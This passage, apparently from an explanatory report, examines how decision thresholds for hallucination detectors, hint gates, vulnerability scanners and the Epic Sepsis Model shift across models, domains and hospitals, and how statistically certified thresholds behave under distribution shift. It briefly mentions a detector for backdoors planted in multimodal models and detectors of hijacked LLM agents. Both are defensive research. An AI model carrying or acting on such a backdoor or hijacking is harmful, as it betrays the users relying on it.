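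None of this makes the transferred thresholds useful. Even at a hallucination rate of 5.7%, the top of the interval, flagging everything would have an F1 of only 0.11. The transfer test cannot show whether the scores themselves also shifted between domains, because F1 changes with the base error rate even when *d* and *r* stay the same.

The false-alarm rate is a better measure for that purpose because it depends only on the correct answers. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026) used it to test a different kind of detector in 20 domains. A cut-off set for 5% false alarms in one domain typically gave 7% in another, but at least 26% in the worst twentieth of pairings. The ranking remained good.

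### A new model behind an old threshold

The scale of the scores can also change when only the model changes. *When to Assist and What to Suggest* (Talukder and Haque, 2026) compares six small models that act as gates for a conversation assistant. The assistant listens to a conversation and offers the user hints of one to three words. At each pause, the gate scores how likely the user is to need a hint, and the assistant offers one if the score reaches the threshold. These gates do not detect hallucinations, but all six models scored the same 28,058 pauses with the same labels, so neither the base rate nor the mix of inputs can explain a difference between their thresholds.

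SmolLM2-360M needed a cut-off of 0.725 to keep false alarms to 2% of the pauses where the user needed no hint, while Gemma-3-270M needed 0.205. The other four models fell between them. If a developer had replaced Gemma with SmolLM2 and left the cut-off at 0.205, the assistant would have interrupted the conversation needlessly more than 2,400 times in the test, compared with about 490 at the intended 2% rate, because SmolLM2's false-alarm rate is already 10% at the higher cut-off of 0.370. The opposite swap would have made the assistant offer too few hints, because Gemma's false-alarm rate is down to 1% at 0.255 and few of its scores are much higher. Talukder and Haque report a worst case in which Gemma-3-270M lost 28.0 F1 points (on a scale of 100) at another model's cut-off.

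A developer who chose the model that ranked the pauses best, RoBERTa-large, would have had the worst-calibrated scores, with an expected calibration error of 0.304. Gemma-3-1B had the lowest error, 0.043, but came fifth of the six models in ranking.

Thresholds were much more stable when the model stayed the same. Across 21 systems, choosing the threshold on separate conversations instead of on the test data lowered F1 by an average of 0.16 points, and never by more than 0.41. So the large losses came from changing the model rather than from thresholds being fragile in general. A language model wrote the main set of conversations and decided where a hint would help, which could affect how well the gates would do with real users. But that hardly explains why six models need such different cut-offs on identical inputs.

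Replacing the model that writes the answers may disrupt a hallucination gate more than replacing a separate detector would. Token probability and agreement between repeated answers come from the answering model, so a new model changes both the score and the base error rate.

Even the best detector may differ between answering models. *Does the Ranking Hold?* compared four detectors on two models of about 3 billion parameters, using 200 trivia questions for each. Semantic entropy was the worst detector for Llama-3.2-3B, with an AUROC of 0.691, and the best for Qwen2.5-3B, with 0.892. A simple measure of word overlap between repeated answers was best for Llama and third for Qwen. The rank correlation between the two models' detector rankings was −0.80, where −1 is a complete reversal.

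This is weak evidence for a real reversal. Four detectors ranked at random would give a correlation of −0.80 or lower one time in six. The Llama model answered only 12 questions correctly and the Qwen model 5, and the detectors' confidence intervals overlap widely within each model. The study compared rankings and did not move any thresholds. A developer therefore has reason to retest a detector on a new model, but cannot predict from these results which detector will perform best.

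Some thresholds still work when the model changes. *HalluProbe* (2026) describes a detector for backdoors, hidden triggers that an attacker plants in a model that handles images and text. Its accuracy varied only marginally when the threshold came from another model or another type of attack. The paper conjectures that its method pushes the scores of clean and tampered models far apart. That would explain the result, because any threshold set in a gap with almost no scores gives nearly the same decisions. The hallucination scores in Cherif's test were far less well separated.

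### A threshold used in a later period

A threshold can also become outdated while the model and the task stay the same. In *X-LocVul*, Le and Huynh (2026) studied a model that estimates whether C or C++ code contains a security vulnerability. They chose a threshold on validation data and applied it to code from a later period, in which 3.43% of the functions were vulnerable. The model detected none of the vulnerable functions in any of five training runs, although its AUROC was still 0.782. Its accuracy was 96.55%, slightly below the 96.57% that a program that never flags anything would have scored.

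The fall to zero was smaller than it looks, because versions of the same detector had caught only 4% to 5% of vulnerable functions on the main test data. The threshold was already extremely strict. The detector's ranking also got worse in the later period, so Le and Huynh do not blame the threshold alone. They did not keep the individual scores, so nobody can now work out how many vulnerabilities a better threshold would have caught.

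Their test on code from other software projects is stronger evidence against the threshold. The basic version of the detector had an AUROC of 0.90 on that code, but at the old threshold it caught only 0.2% of the vulnerable functions. Because it ranked the functions so well, a lower threshold would have caught many more of the vulnerable ones at a modest false-alarm rate.

### Resetting the threshold and what it costs

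The usual response to these results is to reset the threshold for every model and domain. Cherif recommends this for domains, and Talukder and Haque call it a deployment requirement whenever the gate model changes. Le and Huynh add that a team should record which data the threshold came from, the base rate and false-alarm budget it assumed, and when it was last checked. This advice is sound, but the number of labelled examples needed depends on what the threshold has to achieve.

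A false-alarm budget is the target that takes the least labeling when hallucinations are rare, because it needs only correct answers, and almost every answer is correct. To measure the share of hallucinations the detector catches (its recall), a team also needs examples of hallucinations. If 2.5% of answers are hallucinations, the team has to label about 2,000 answers to find 50, compared with about 54 if 93% are. Even 50 hallucinations give an imprecise estimate. If the detector catches 40 of them, the 95% confidence interval for its recall runs from about 67% to 89%.

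Without that filter, Lin and colleagues' authentic reviews included one with a hallucination for every 58, and checking each review means comparing it with a long technical paper. Talukder and Haque chose their thresholds using 26,410 labelled pauses, about 3,400 of which called for a hint. Few organisations have that many labels for each subject their users ask about. If a company wanted to find 50 hallucinations in each of four subjects, and 2.5% of its answers contained one, it would have to label 8,000 answers. At two minutes per answer, that would take about 267 hours.

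A team has to label new answers when it changes the model that writes them. If it changes only the detector, it can keep the old answers and labels and rescore the answers with the new detector, which takes little work.

Labelling only the flagged answers takes much less work. In the peer-review test, it would have meant checking 272 reviews instead of 1,161. Where people review every flag anyway, as Kim and colleagues say they must for citations, the labels take no extra work. The team can calculate the precision of flags directly from these labels, but not how many hallucinations the detector missed. To estimate that, it still needs to label a random sample of unflagged answers, in which hallucinations are even rarer.

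Unlabelled data can replace only some of this work. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026), which concerns a different kind of detector, found that resetting thresholds on 200 unlabelled cases helped only partly. This fits Afrin and Shihab's proof that calibration in a new domain cannot be guaranteed without labels or further assumptions.

Sometimes a new threshold is not enough to make a detector work on a new subject or model. *Mycelium* (2026), a review of hallucination detection, concludes that training a detector on more labelled examples often improves it on familiar data but makes it less portable to other models and domains. *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* studied detectors that use individual neurons inside a language model, and some ranked answers worse than chance in a new domain. Changing the threshold does not change the ranking,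 so the study calls for retraining the detector on labels from the new domain.

Resetting the threshold also doesn't prevent low precision when hallucinations are rare. In Cherif's table, the threshold tuned on the commonsense answers had an F1 of only 0.19 on those same answers. For 90% of flags to be right at that hallucination rate, a detector that catches 80% of hallucinations would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.23%, or one false alarm in every 440 correct answers. A stricter threshold can reduce false alarms that far without missing most of the hallucinations only if the score separates hallucinations from correct answers very well.

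## A hospital alert threshold checked after deployment

Hundreds of hospitals used alerts from the Epic Sepsis Model before independent researchers had published how often those alerts were right. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment improves a patient's chances of survival. Epic Systems supplies the model as part of its electronic health record software. Every 15 minutes, the model uses a patient's vital signs, laboratory results, medication and other records to calculate a score from 0 to 100. If the score reaches the hospital's threshold, clinicians receive an alert.

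Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that Epic developed the first version of its sepsis model on data from 405,000 patient encounters. When the first independent validation appeared in 2021, 170 Epic customers were using the model, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*.

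Precision is calculated the same way for sepsis alerts as for hallucination flags, and in both cases it depends on the base rate and on the site where the threshold is used. But the sepsis model predicts an illness and writes no text, so its error rates don't show how well a hallucination detector will do. Sepsis may also begin hours after the score, and an alert can change the treatment, whereas a hallucination is already in the answer when a detector scores it.

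### The validation at Michigan Medicine

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) covers 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan's health system between December 2018 and October 2019. Patients developed sepsis during 2,552 of these stays (6.6%). The study used Michigan Medicine's cut-off score of 6, which was within the range suggested by Epic, the model's developer.

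The model raised alerts in 6,971 stays and missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases. The other figures follow from these counts. It caught 2,552 − 1,709 = 843 cases, a sensitivity of 33%. The remaining 6,128 alerts were false. As there were 35,903 stays without sepsis, the false-alarm rate was 17% and the specificity 83%. The precision of flags was 843 / 6,971, or 12%. The formula gives the same result from the rates:

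0.066 × 0.33 / (0.066 × 0.33 + 0.934 × 0.17) = 0.12

Clinicians would therefore have to evaluate about eight patients with alerts to find one with sepsis. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* gives the same number, but Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model* gives 15, which does not fit the counts.

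The scores were also badly calibrated. They reflect the percentage chance of sepsis in the next six hours, according to the University of Michigan's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*. If they were calibrated, sepsis would follow within six hours for at least 6% of the scores at or above the cut-off. But clinicians who re-evaluated a patient every time the score passed 6 would have needed 109 evaluations to find one case in the next four hours. That is less than 1%, and two more hours could hardly raise it to 6%.

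The next table applies Michigan's sensitivity and false-alarm rate to other sepsis rates. Only the 6.6% is measured; the other rates are invented.

| Share of stays with sepsis | Correct alerts per 1,000 stays | False alerts per 1,000 stays | Precision of flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 7 | 167 | 4% |
| 6.6% (Michigan) | 22 | 159 | 12% |
| 10% | 33 | 153 | 18% |
| 20% | 66 | 136 | 33% |

An alert multiplies the odds that a patient has sepsis by only about 1.9, which is the alert rate among patients with sepsis (0.33) divided by the rate among those without it (0.17). For half the alerts to be right, about a third of all patients would need to have sepsis.

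### Epic's reply

Epic objected that the researchers had tested a hypothetical configuration without the tuning that should come before real use. In a statement that Jercich quotes, the company said that 6 was a low cut-off for rapid response teams that want to check many patients, and that a higher one would suit attending physicians and nurses. Epic's *For Clinicians, by Clinicians* (2021), posted the week after the study, adds that the company provides a tool for each health system to measure the model's performance on its own patients.

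Epic is right that the best cut-off depends on who receives the alerts. Aquino describes an Epic report in which the precision of flags was 16% at a cut-off of 4 and 50% at a cut-off of 40. But at Michigan the model missed 67% of sepsis cases at a cut-off of 6, and raising the cut-off could only have increased that share. The choice of cut-off also cannot explain the model's weak ranking of patients. Its AUROC was 0.63, compared with 0.76 to 0.83 in Epic's documentation.

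The two sides also drew opposite conclusions from the same 183 patients with sepsis, whom the model flagged and who did not get antibiotics before sepsis or within three hours after it. Epic saw them as people whom clinicians might otherwise have missed, while Wong and colleagues pointed out that they made up only 7% of all sepsis cases. Healthcare Innovation reports that 60% of the 1,709 patients whom the model missed got timely antibiotics anyway, which leaves about 684 who did not. By this estimate, the model flagged 183 of about 867 patients without timely treatment, or 21%, with 38 alerts for each of the 183. This is more useful than 7% suggests, but a hospital might still find 38 alerts too many.

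### What counts as sepsis, and when it begins

A harder disagreement was about the labels. When Epic developed the model, it counted cases that hospitals had billed as sepsis and set the onset at the time a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics or lab work. Karandeep Singh, who co-led the Michigan study, objected that hospitals bill differently and that clinicians miss sepsis. His team defined sepsis using federal surveillance criteria together with diagnosis codes backed by clinical signs, and left out alerts that came after a clinician had intervened. According to the University of Michigan, Singh said the two sides defined sepsis and its onset differently, but he did not call Epic's analysis wrong.

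The timing matters because a model can learn from what clinicians do. The original version used antibiotics as an input, so its score could rise because a doctor already suspected an infection. Kamran and colleagues tested this in 2024. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) reports that the AUROC in their test fell from 0.62 to 0.47 when only scores from before treatment counted. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) describes accuracy before any treatment or test as no better than a coin toss.

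Epic defended its model by citing a study at Prisma Health in South Carolina, which identified sepsis from diagnosis codes and found an AUROC of 0.83. At a cut-off of 5, the model caught 86% of cases, with a false-alarm rate of 19%. Its precision was 34%, compared with 12% at Michigan. Sepsis was more common at Prisma, at 10.2%, but this explains less than half of the difference in precision. At Michigan's sepsis rate, Prisma's error rates would still have given a precision of 24%. The rest of the difference comes from some mixture of different patients, labels and timing, and the published figures are not enough to separate their effects.

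The Prisma researchers also reported 44% lower odds of dying from sepsis in hospital after the alerts began. Dutta and colleagues think this result may be seriously biased, because the study identified sepsis patients by billing codes and because heightened awareness may have led staff to detect more of the mild cases.

Differences between hospitals alone could produce a gap about as large as the disputed one. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, ran the original model at four health systems, using the same definition of sepsis at each. Its AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84, a spread almost as large as the gap between the Michigan result and the top of Epic's range.

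### Where the model works worse

Lyons, Hofford and colleagues (2023), in *Factors Associated With Variability in the Performance*, compared the original model across nine hospitals in one network. The model performed worse where sepsis was more common and where more patients had cancer or several illnesses at once, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. This may be because sepsis is harder to tell apart from the other symptoms of very sick patients.

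With such a spectrum effect, the precision of flags might not rise with the sepsis rate in the way the table above suggests. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) give an example from 31,951 hospital stays in the Boston area in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. They tested the second version of the model, without local training, at a cut-off of 25, which Epic recommends for a first evaluation.

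Sepsis was ten times as common in patients over 69 as in those under 34 (7.0% against 0.7%), yet flags were less precise in the older group (13.7% against 22.9%). The same cut-off wrongly flagged 0.8% of the younger patients without sepsis and 32.2% of the older ones. If the sensitivity and false-alarm rate had been the same in the older group as in the younger, about 77% of the older group's alerts would have been right. A hallucination detector moved to harder questions could lose precision in the same way if it also flags more of the correct answers.

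A fixed cut-off can also perform differently when the patients at the same hospitals change. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (2021) counted alerts at a cut-off of 6 before COVID-19 and during its first months, with at most one alert per patient per day. The University of Michigan reports that alerts jumped even though the hospitals had fewer patients after cancelling elective surgery. We cannot tell from the counts alone how many of the extra alerts were correct.

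### The revised model

Epic released the second version in 2022. It replaces a simple weighted formula with a large set of decision trees, and a health system can train it on its own past patients. Epic also changed its definition of sepsis to Sepsis-3, a clinical standard based on suspected infection and failing organs. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used this version, while more than 100 organisations still used the original.

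The 2026 study by Wong and colleagues evaluated the second version on 227,091 patient encounters. Each of the four health systems had first trained it on local data. For each system, the researchers found the cut-off at which the model caught 60% of sepsis cases. The last column of the table is calculated from the study's sepsis rates and precision figures.

| Health system | Sepsis rate | AUROC | Cut-off | Precision of flags | Factor by which an alert multiplies the odds of sepsis |
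|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 3.5 |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 5.1 |
| Emory Healthcare | 3.5% | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 9.2 |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 13.6 |

Training the model locally did not put its scores on a common scale. A cut-off of 14 at Michigan caught the same share of sepsis cases as a cut-off of 37 at Emory, so using Emory's cut-off at Michigan would have caught fewer than 60% of cases there. The model ranked patients best at MetroHealth, but its alerts were correct less often there than in Oregon, where sepsis was more than three times as common. If an alert had raised the odds of sepsis by the same factor in Oregon as at MetroHealth, about 48% of Oregon's alerts would have been correct, instead of 26%.

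The second version is better than the first. On the same patients and at the same sensitivity, the first version's flags had a precision of 7% to 14%, about half that of the second. Epic's own figures also held up much better this time. The company had reported an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.86, and three of the four systems came within or above that range. The AUROC stayed between 0.80 and 0.90 even when only scores from before clinicians' first sign of suspicion were counted.

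However, the 60% sensitivity leaves out some patients. Epic advises against relying on scores from the first hour if there is no blood count yet, so the study excluded patients who developed sepsis within that hour and had no blood count yet. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan, and counting them as missed lowers the sensitivity there from 60% to about 42%.

The labels also depend on clinicians' decisions. Sepsis-3, as the study applied it, requires orders for a culture and for antibiotics, so a patient whose sepsis nobody treated doesn't count as a case. An alert may prompt those orders and so make the patient more likely to count as one. Wong and colleagues acknowledge this risk, but the share of patients with sepsis did not change noticeably after the new model was deployed.

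Dutta and colleagues avoided that feedback by running the locally trained model in the Mass General Brigham hospitals without showing clinicians its scores. They compared three definitions of sepsis over 198,494 encounters. Under Sepsis-3, a cut-off of 9 caught 82% of cases, and 11.4% of alerts were right. Under the definition that hospitals use for federal quality reporting, the model ranked patients better (an AUROC of 0.94 against 0.89), but 6.8% of alerts were right. Only 1.2% of encounters met that definition, compared with 2.9% for Sepsis-3. Under the third definition, which public health agencies use for surveillance, it was 5.9%. A stricter or looser definition of hallucination would likewise change the base rate, and therefore the precision of flags, even if the detector and the answers stayed the same.

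Precision also depends on whether researchers count patients or individual scores. Tuttle and colleagues found that 14.5% of the patients the model flagged developed sepsis, or about six false alerts for every true one. When they checked hour by hour whether sepsis followed a high score within eight hours, precision was about 4%, or 24 false alerts for every true one. Hospitals often mute repeated alerts to spare their staff. In this study, muting them for eight hours lowered the AUROC from 0.62 to 0.53, probably because early false alarms suppressed later alerts that would have been correct.

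Operators of detectors that check an answer sentence by sentence have to make a similar choice. Suppose a detector wrongly flags 2% of correct sentences, independently of one another. In an answer of 20 correct sentences, the chance of at least one false flag is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or 33%. An operator who blocks every answer with a flagged sentence would withhold about a third of such answers.

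## Thresholds that come with a statistical guarantee

The teams in the earlier cases chose thresholds that looked good on their tuning data, without allowing for chance. With a method such as Learn-then-Test or conformal risk control, a team can choose a threshold and state how confident it is that the error rate among accepted answers stays below a target. The guarantee covers new questions from the same population as the tuning data, so it may not hold if the distribution shifts.

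### Why the best-looking threshold disappoints

Suppose a company wants at most 10% of its released answers to be wrong. One cut-off accepts 200 of the tuning answers, and its true error rate, the share of accepted answers that are wrong in the long run, is 12%. (These numbers are invented, as are those in the next two subsections unless a study is named.) The company should expect 24 errors among the 200, but in 23% of samples it will find 20 or fewer by chance and wrongly conclude that the cut-off meets the target. If the true error rate were exactly 10%, it would find 20 or fewer in 56% of samples, so an observed rate of 10% is little evidence that the true rate is below 10%.

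Trying many cut-offs makes this worse, because the company keeps the most permissive one that looks good, and a cut-off can look good by luck. Requiring 90% confidence for each cut-off does not solve the problem, because a test at that level still passes a slightly too permissive cut-off up to one time in ten. If the company ran 20 such tests on separate samples, the chance of at least one wrong pass could be as high as 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%. The chance is lower when the cut-offs are tested on the same answers, because they share most of their errors, but it can still be far above 10%.

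*When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (Kotte, 2026) describes this kind of mistake in an earlier version of the study's own software, which searched all the cut-offs without a stopping rule. With that version, the thresholds for one model, Ministral-8B, missed their targets on test data in 22 of 32 combinations of dataset and target. Kotte corrected other faults along with the search, so the search alone may not explain all 22 misses.

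### Testing cut-offs from strict to permissive

The corrected procedure, which follows Learn-then-Test, avoids the problem by fixing the order of the tests. Before looking at any labels, the team lists its candidate cut-offs from strictest to most permissive. It then tests them in that order. For each cut-off, it counts the errors among the accepted tuning answers and computes an upper confidence bound on the true error rate. The cut-off passes if the bound is at or below the target. The team stops at the first failure and uses the last cut-off that passed.

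The example scan below uses a target error rate of 10% and 90% confidence. The fourth column gives the probability of finding the observed number of errors or fewer if the true error rate were exactly 10%. A cut-off passes if this probability is at most 10%, or equivalently, if the exact 90% upper confidence bound on the error rate is no higher than the target.

| Cut-off | Answers accepted | Errors | Probability of so few errors at a true rate of 10% | Result |
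|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 60 | 1 | 1.4% | Pass |
| 0.90 | 120 | 5 | 1.6% | Pass |
| 0.85 | 200 | 12 | 3.2% | Pass |
| 0.80 | 260 | 22 | 24% | Fail, stop |
| 0.75 | 340 | 24 | 4% | Not tested |

The company uses 0.85. It cannot use 0.75, even though that cut-off would have passed, because the guarantee depends on stopping at the first failure.

The scan can certify an unsafe cut-off, meaning one whose true error rate is above the target, only if it passes the first such cut-off on the list. The test wrongly passes that cut-off at most 10% of the time, so the chance of certifying any unsafe cut-off is at most 10%, however long the list is. This holds even when precision does not rise steadily with the cut-off, as in Doku's film ratings.

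A team that wants to test the cut-offs in any order can instead divide the permitted 10% chance of a wrong result among the tests. With 20 candidates, each test may be wrong only 0.5% of the time, so a cut-off that accepts 200 answers passes with at most 9 errors, compared with 14 in the scan.

### Twelve errors in 200 accepted answers

The result also depends on which upper bound the team uses. For answers that are either right or wrong, the exact binomial bound is the highest true error rate that would still give a 10% chance of seeing no more errors than the team observed. For 12 errors in 200 answers, this bound is 8.8%, so the cut-off passes.

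Hoeffding's bound adds a fixed margin to the observed error rate. For *n* accepted answers and a permitted chance *δ* of being wrong, here 0.10,

upper bound = errors / *n* + √(ln(1/*δ*) / (2*n*))

Hoeffding's bound adds a margin of √(2.303 / 400) = 0.076 to the observed error rate, which gives 6.0% + 7.6% = 13.6%, so the same cut-off fails. With 15 errors, the cut-off fails under both the exact bound (10.5%) and Hoeffding's (15.1%). Hoeffding's bound would allow at most 4 errors in 200.

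Hoeffding's bound is so much stricter because its margin is the same at every error rate. The margin has to be wide enough for rates near 50%, where samples vary most, so it is wider than necessary near 10%. But the bound also works when answers get partial credit, such as when a system finds three of the four names in a passage.

Kotte compares Hoeffding's bound with two other methods that also allow partial credit. The empirical Bernstein bound uses a smaller margin when the observed results vary little. The third method is a betting game that starts with a stake of 1 and bets repeatedly that errors are rarer than the target. At a 10% target and Kotte's largest permitted bet, each correct answer multiplies the stake by 1.05 and each wrong one by 0.55. If the true error rate is at or above the target, the game is at best fair, and the chance that the stake ever grows tenfold is at most one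 in ten, so a stake that reaches 10 is enough to pass the cut-off.

The methods differ most when data are scarce. To certify a 10% target from accepted answers without a single error, the exact bound needs 22 of them, the betting game 49, the Bernstein bound 71 and Hoeffding's bound 150. (The last figure is for Kotte's version, which replaces ln(1/*δ*) with ln(2/*δ*); the version above needs 116.)

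### A guarantee on average and a guarantee for one tuning set

The scan guarantees that at least 90% of the tuning sets a team could have drawn lead to a threshold that meets the target or to no threshold at all. The original form of conformal risk control gives a weaker guarantee, because the error rate has to meet the target only on average over tuning sets. If half of all tuning sets led to a threshold with 4% errors and half to one with 16%, the average would meet a 10% target, but a team would have an even chance of using one with 16% errors, well above the target. Kotte applies the name "conformal risk control" to the stronger guarantee, so a buyer cannot tell from the name alone which guarantee a product offers.

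The two forms can also count errors differently. *Decoupling Solving from Abstention* (Chen and Li, 2026) uses the average form for models that solve mathematics problems within a fixed number of tokens. Its rule limits wrong released answers as a share of all problems, including those where the system withheld its answer. With 200 labelled problems and a 10% target, 201 × 0.10 = 20.1, which rounds down to 20. Subtracting one gives 19, the most wrong answers the system may release on the tuning data at the chosen cut-off.

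For Qwen3-8B on Omni-MATH, a set of problems from outside its training data, choosing the cut-off on labelled Omni-MATH problems reduced wrong released answers from 30.3% to 5.8% of all problems, which met the target of 6.5%. But the system released correct answers on only 16.6% of the problems, so 5.8 / (5.8 + 16.6), or 26%, of the answers it released were wrong. Chen and Li point out that their measure differs from the error rate among released answers. Users see only the released answers, so they could mistake the 6.5% target for the error rate among those answers.

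### Kotte's certificates on matching data

Kotte tested the stronger guarantee on eight datasets and six open-weight models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. The tasks were finding names in text, answering questions, picking multiple-choice answers and extracting fields into JSON. Each of the 716 configurations combined a model, a dataset, a confidence score and a target between 5% and 20%. Kotte chose thresholds on 60% of each dataset and checked them on the other 40%, so the tuning and test data came from the same population.

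Hoeffding's bound certified a threshold in 51 configurations, the Bernstein bound in 72 and the betting game in 80. In the main data split, all of these thresholds met their targets on the test set. Over five random splits, only one configuration missed its target, and it did so once with each method.

This is a preprint by one independent researcher. Its clean record comes mostly from the easiest task, JSON extraction, which accounts for 47 of the 51 Hoeffding certificates and 72 of the 80 from the betting game. The models' average error on that task was about 3%, so a gate could usually release almost everything and still meet the target. For the other three tasks, no method certified any threshold at a target of 5% or 10%. The results support the mathematics but provide little evidence about cases where a gate would have to remove many errors.

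### How many answers a gate must withhold

When the base error rate is above the target, a gate has to withhold some answers, and simple arithmetic gives the minimum. Let *μ* be the base error rate, *α* the target and *p* the share of answers released. At most *α*·*p* of all answers can be both wrong and released. The withheld answers make up 1 − *p* of the total, so they can contain at most that many errors. Together these must account for every error:

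*μ* ≤ *α*·*p* + (1 − *p*)

Solving for the share withheld gives

1 − *p* ≥ (*μ* − *α*) / (1 − *α*)

Kotte uses the example of the 72-billion-parameter model on names in news articles, where *μ* = 0.24. For a target of 0.10, the gate must withhold at least 0.14 / 0.90 = 15.6% of answers. If each answer were simply right or wrong, 760 of 1,000 would be correct. For 90% of the released answers to be correct, the gate could release at most 760 / 0.9 = 844. It would have to withhold at least 156, and withholding only 156 would be enough only if all of them were wrong. For the 3-billion-parameter model, with *μ* = 0.42, the minimum is 35.6%.

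A gate withholds the minimum share of answers only if it ranks every correct answer above every wrong one. Suppose a gate accepts 70% of correct answers (an invented figure) at *μ* = 0.24. By the odds formula, it can accept at most 24.6% of wrong answers and still reach 90% precision, so it withholds at least 41% of all answers. The minimum is also uncertain when *μ* is estimated from a sample. With 1,000 labelled answers, Kotte's correction would lower the minimum from 15.6% to about 11%.

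Kotte seems to give the minimum too much weight in treating it as the main reason so few configurations could be certified. A minimum of 15.6% still allows a gate to release 84% of the answers. The confidence scores were a bigger problem. Kotte had only two for the 72-billion-parameter model, both based on token probabilities, and on this dataset their AUROC averaged about 0.54 across models, barely better than chance. If a score is uninformative, the accepted answers are wrong as often as all answers, so no cut-off can meet a target below the base error rate. The lowest target Kotte could certify for this model was 25%, just above its base error rate of 24%.

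The scan's starting point may also have prevented some certificates. Kotte's scan begins with the strictest cut-off that accepts at least 20 tuning answers, but at a 10% target even the betting game needs 49 accepted answers without an error. If the first cut-off accepts fewer than 49, it fails and ends the scan, even if later cut-offs would have passed. A team can avoid this by starting with a cut-off that accepts enough answers to pass if none are wrong.

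### Certified thresholds on shifted data

Kotte also moved thresholds to other datasets without retuning them, from news to social media or Wikipedia for the names task and from TriviaQA to Natural Questions for question answering. Of 16 transfers, 14 missed the 10% target, and the two that met it accepted almost nothing. In the four question-answering transfers, between 39% and 56% of accepted answers were wrong.

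These failures show how far a cut-off tuned for 10% can miss when base error rates on the new data are between 40% and 84%. They are consistent with the theory, because its guarantee does not extend to a different population. They may not even be failures of valid certificates, since Kotte's corrected results contain no certified threshold at 10% for either task.

Saeed, Kumar and colleagues give a better test in *SHIFT-JEV* (October 2026). They studied language models that choose from a fixed list of options, for example to route a customer's message. They trained two Qwen3 models, with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters, three times each. They certified cut-offs with a scan like the one above and the exact binomial bound, then checked them in nine changed settings, for 27 tests per model. The changes included new subjects, changes in how often each option was correct, and altered option lists.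 The table shows results for a 10% target.

| Score and rule | Misses in 27 tests, 0.6B model | Coverage, 0.6B | Misses in 27 tests, 4B model | Coverage, 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest option probability, certified cut-off | 15 | 43% | 5 | 56% |
| Learned uncertainty score, certified cut-off | 5 | 38% | 3 | 56% |
| Conformal prediction sets | 14 | 54% | 9 | 74% |
| Combined learned score, stricter of two certified cut-offs | 3 | 33% | 2 | 53% |

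The first two rows use the same tuning data and the same test, so only the score differs. The learned score combines the highest probability with its lead over the second-highest, the overall spread of the probabilities and the number of options. Saeed and colleagues think it transfers better because a given highest probability means different things in lists of 4 and 77 options. The method in the third row guarantees only that a set of options contains the right one, not that a released answer is correct. The last row uses the lower-risk of two cut-offs, one certified on familiar data and the other on two deliberately different datasets. The researchers found this rule after seeing the results and say it needs confirmation.

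The low miss counts are partly due to settings where the gate accepted no answers and so could not miss. In the one training run for which Saeed and colleagues report results by setting, the second row's gate accepted no answers in two of the nine settings with the smaller model and in three with the larger. At a 5% target, their full method could not certify any cut-off in most runs, and they call its zero misses vacuous.

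In a further test, they removed the right option from the list, so every possible answer was wrong. The learned score's gate withheld only 36% of the smaller model's answers and 17% of the larger model's. The guarantee does not help in this case, because the tuning data contained no such questions and the models were still confident in their answers.

### Reweighting the tuning data

If only the mix of questions has changed (a covariate shift), a team can correct for it without new labels. The team weights each tuning answer by how common its kind of question is in deployment, divided by how common it was in the tuning data.

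In the earlier invented example, lookups fell from 80% to 20% of questions and multi-step questions rose from 20% to 80%. Each lookup therefore gets a weight of 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25, and each multi-step question gets a weight of 0.8 / 0.2 = 4. After weighting, the correct accepted answers total 576 × 0.25 (lookups) + 50 × 4 (multi-step) = 344, and the wrong ones total 16 × 0.25 + 40 × 4 = 164. The weighted precision is 344 / (344 + 164) = 68%, which is the true deployment precision.

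Weighting makes the estimate less certain. The 90 multi-step answers carry 71% of the total weight, and by the usual formula, (sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights), the 682 accepted answers give about as much certainty as 175 unweighted ones. Weighting also requires overlap, meaning that the tuning data must include every kind of question found in deployment. If it had contained no multi-step questions, no weight could have made up for them.

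The weights in this example are exact, but a real team has to estimate them from unlabelled questions. *Certify or Refuse* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) tests a method that issues a certificate only if the data support both that the error rate among released answers stays below a target and that the system answers at least a minimum share of questions. In an audit of 1,024 simulated settings, the method issued certificates in 583 with the true weights and in 8 with estimated weights. The audit found no violations in either case. Three methods that do not guarantee both conditions under shift had significant violations in 40, 108 and 662 settings.

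In at least 575 settings, then, uncertainty about the weights prevented a certificate that the true weights would have supported. The estimated version also assumes that the team can sort the questions in advance into kinds that each have a constant weight. Liu and colleagues prove that when only an upper limit on the weights is known, there are situations in which no valid method can reliably certify every threshold that qualifies, however much data it has.

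When they applied the method to real data, with SQuAD for tuning and NewsQA as the target, it refused. Kamath's model had lost a lot of accuracy on this same pair. A later diagnosis estimated that the system could not answer the required minimum share of NewsQA questions within the error target, so the refusal may have been correct. But the method had also refused in 1,016 of 1,024 simulated settings, so it would probably have refused here even if the target had been achievable. A refusal by this method is therefore only weak evidence that a target is out of reach.

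### Adjusting the threshold after each answer

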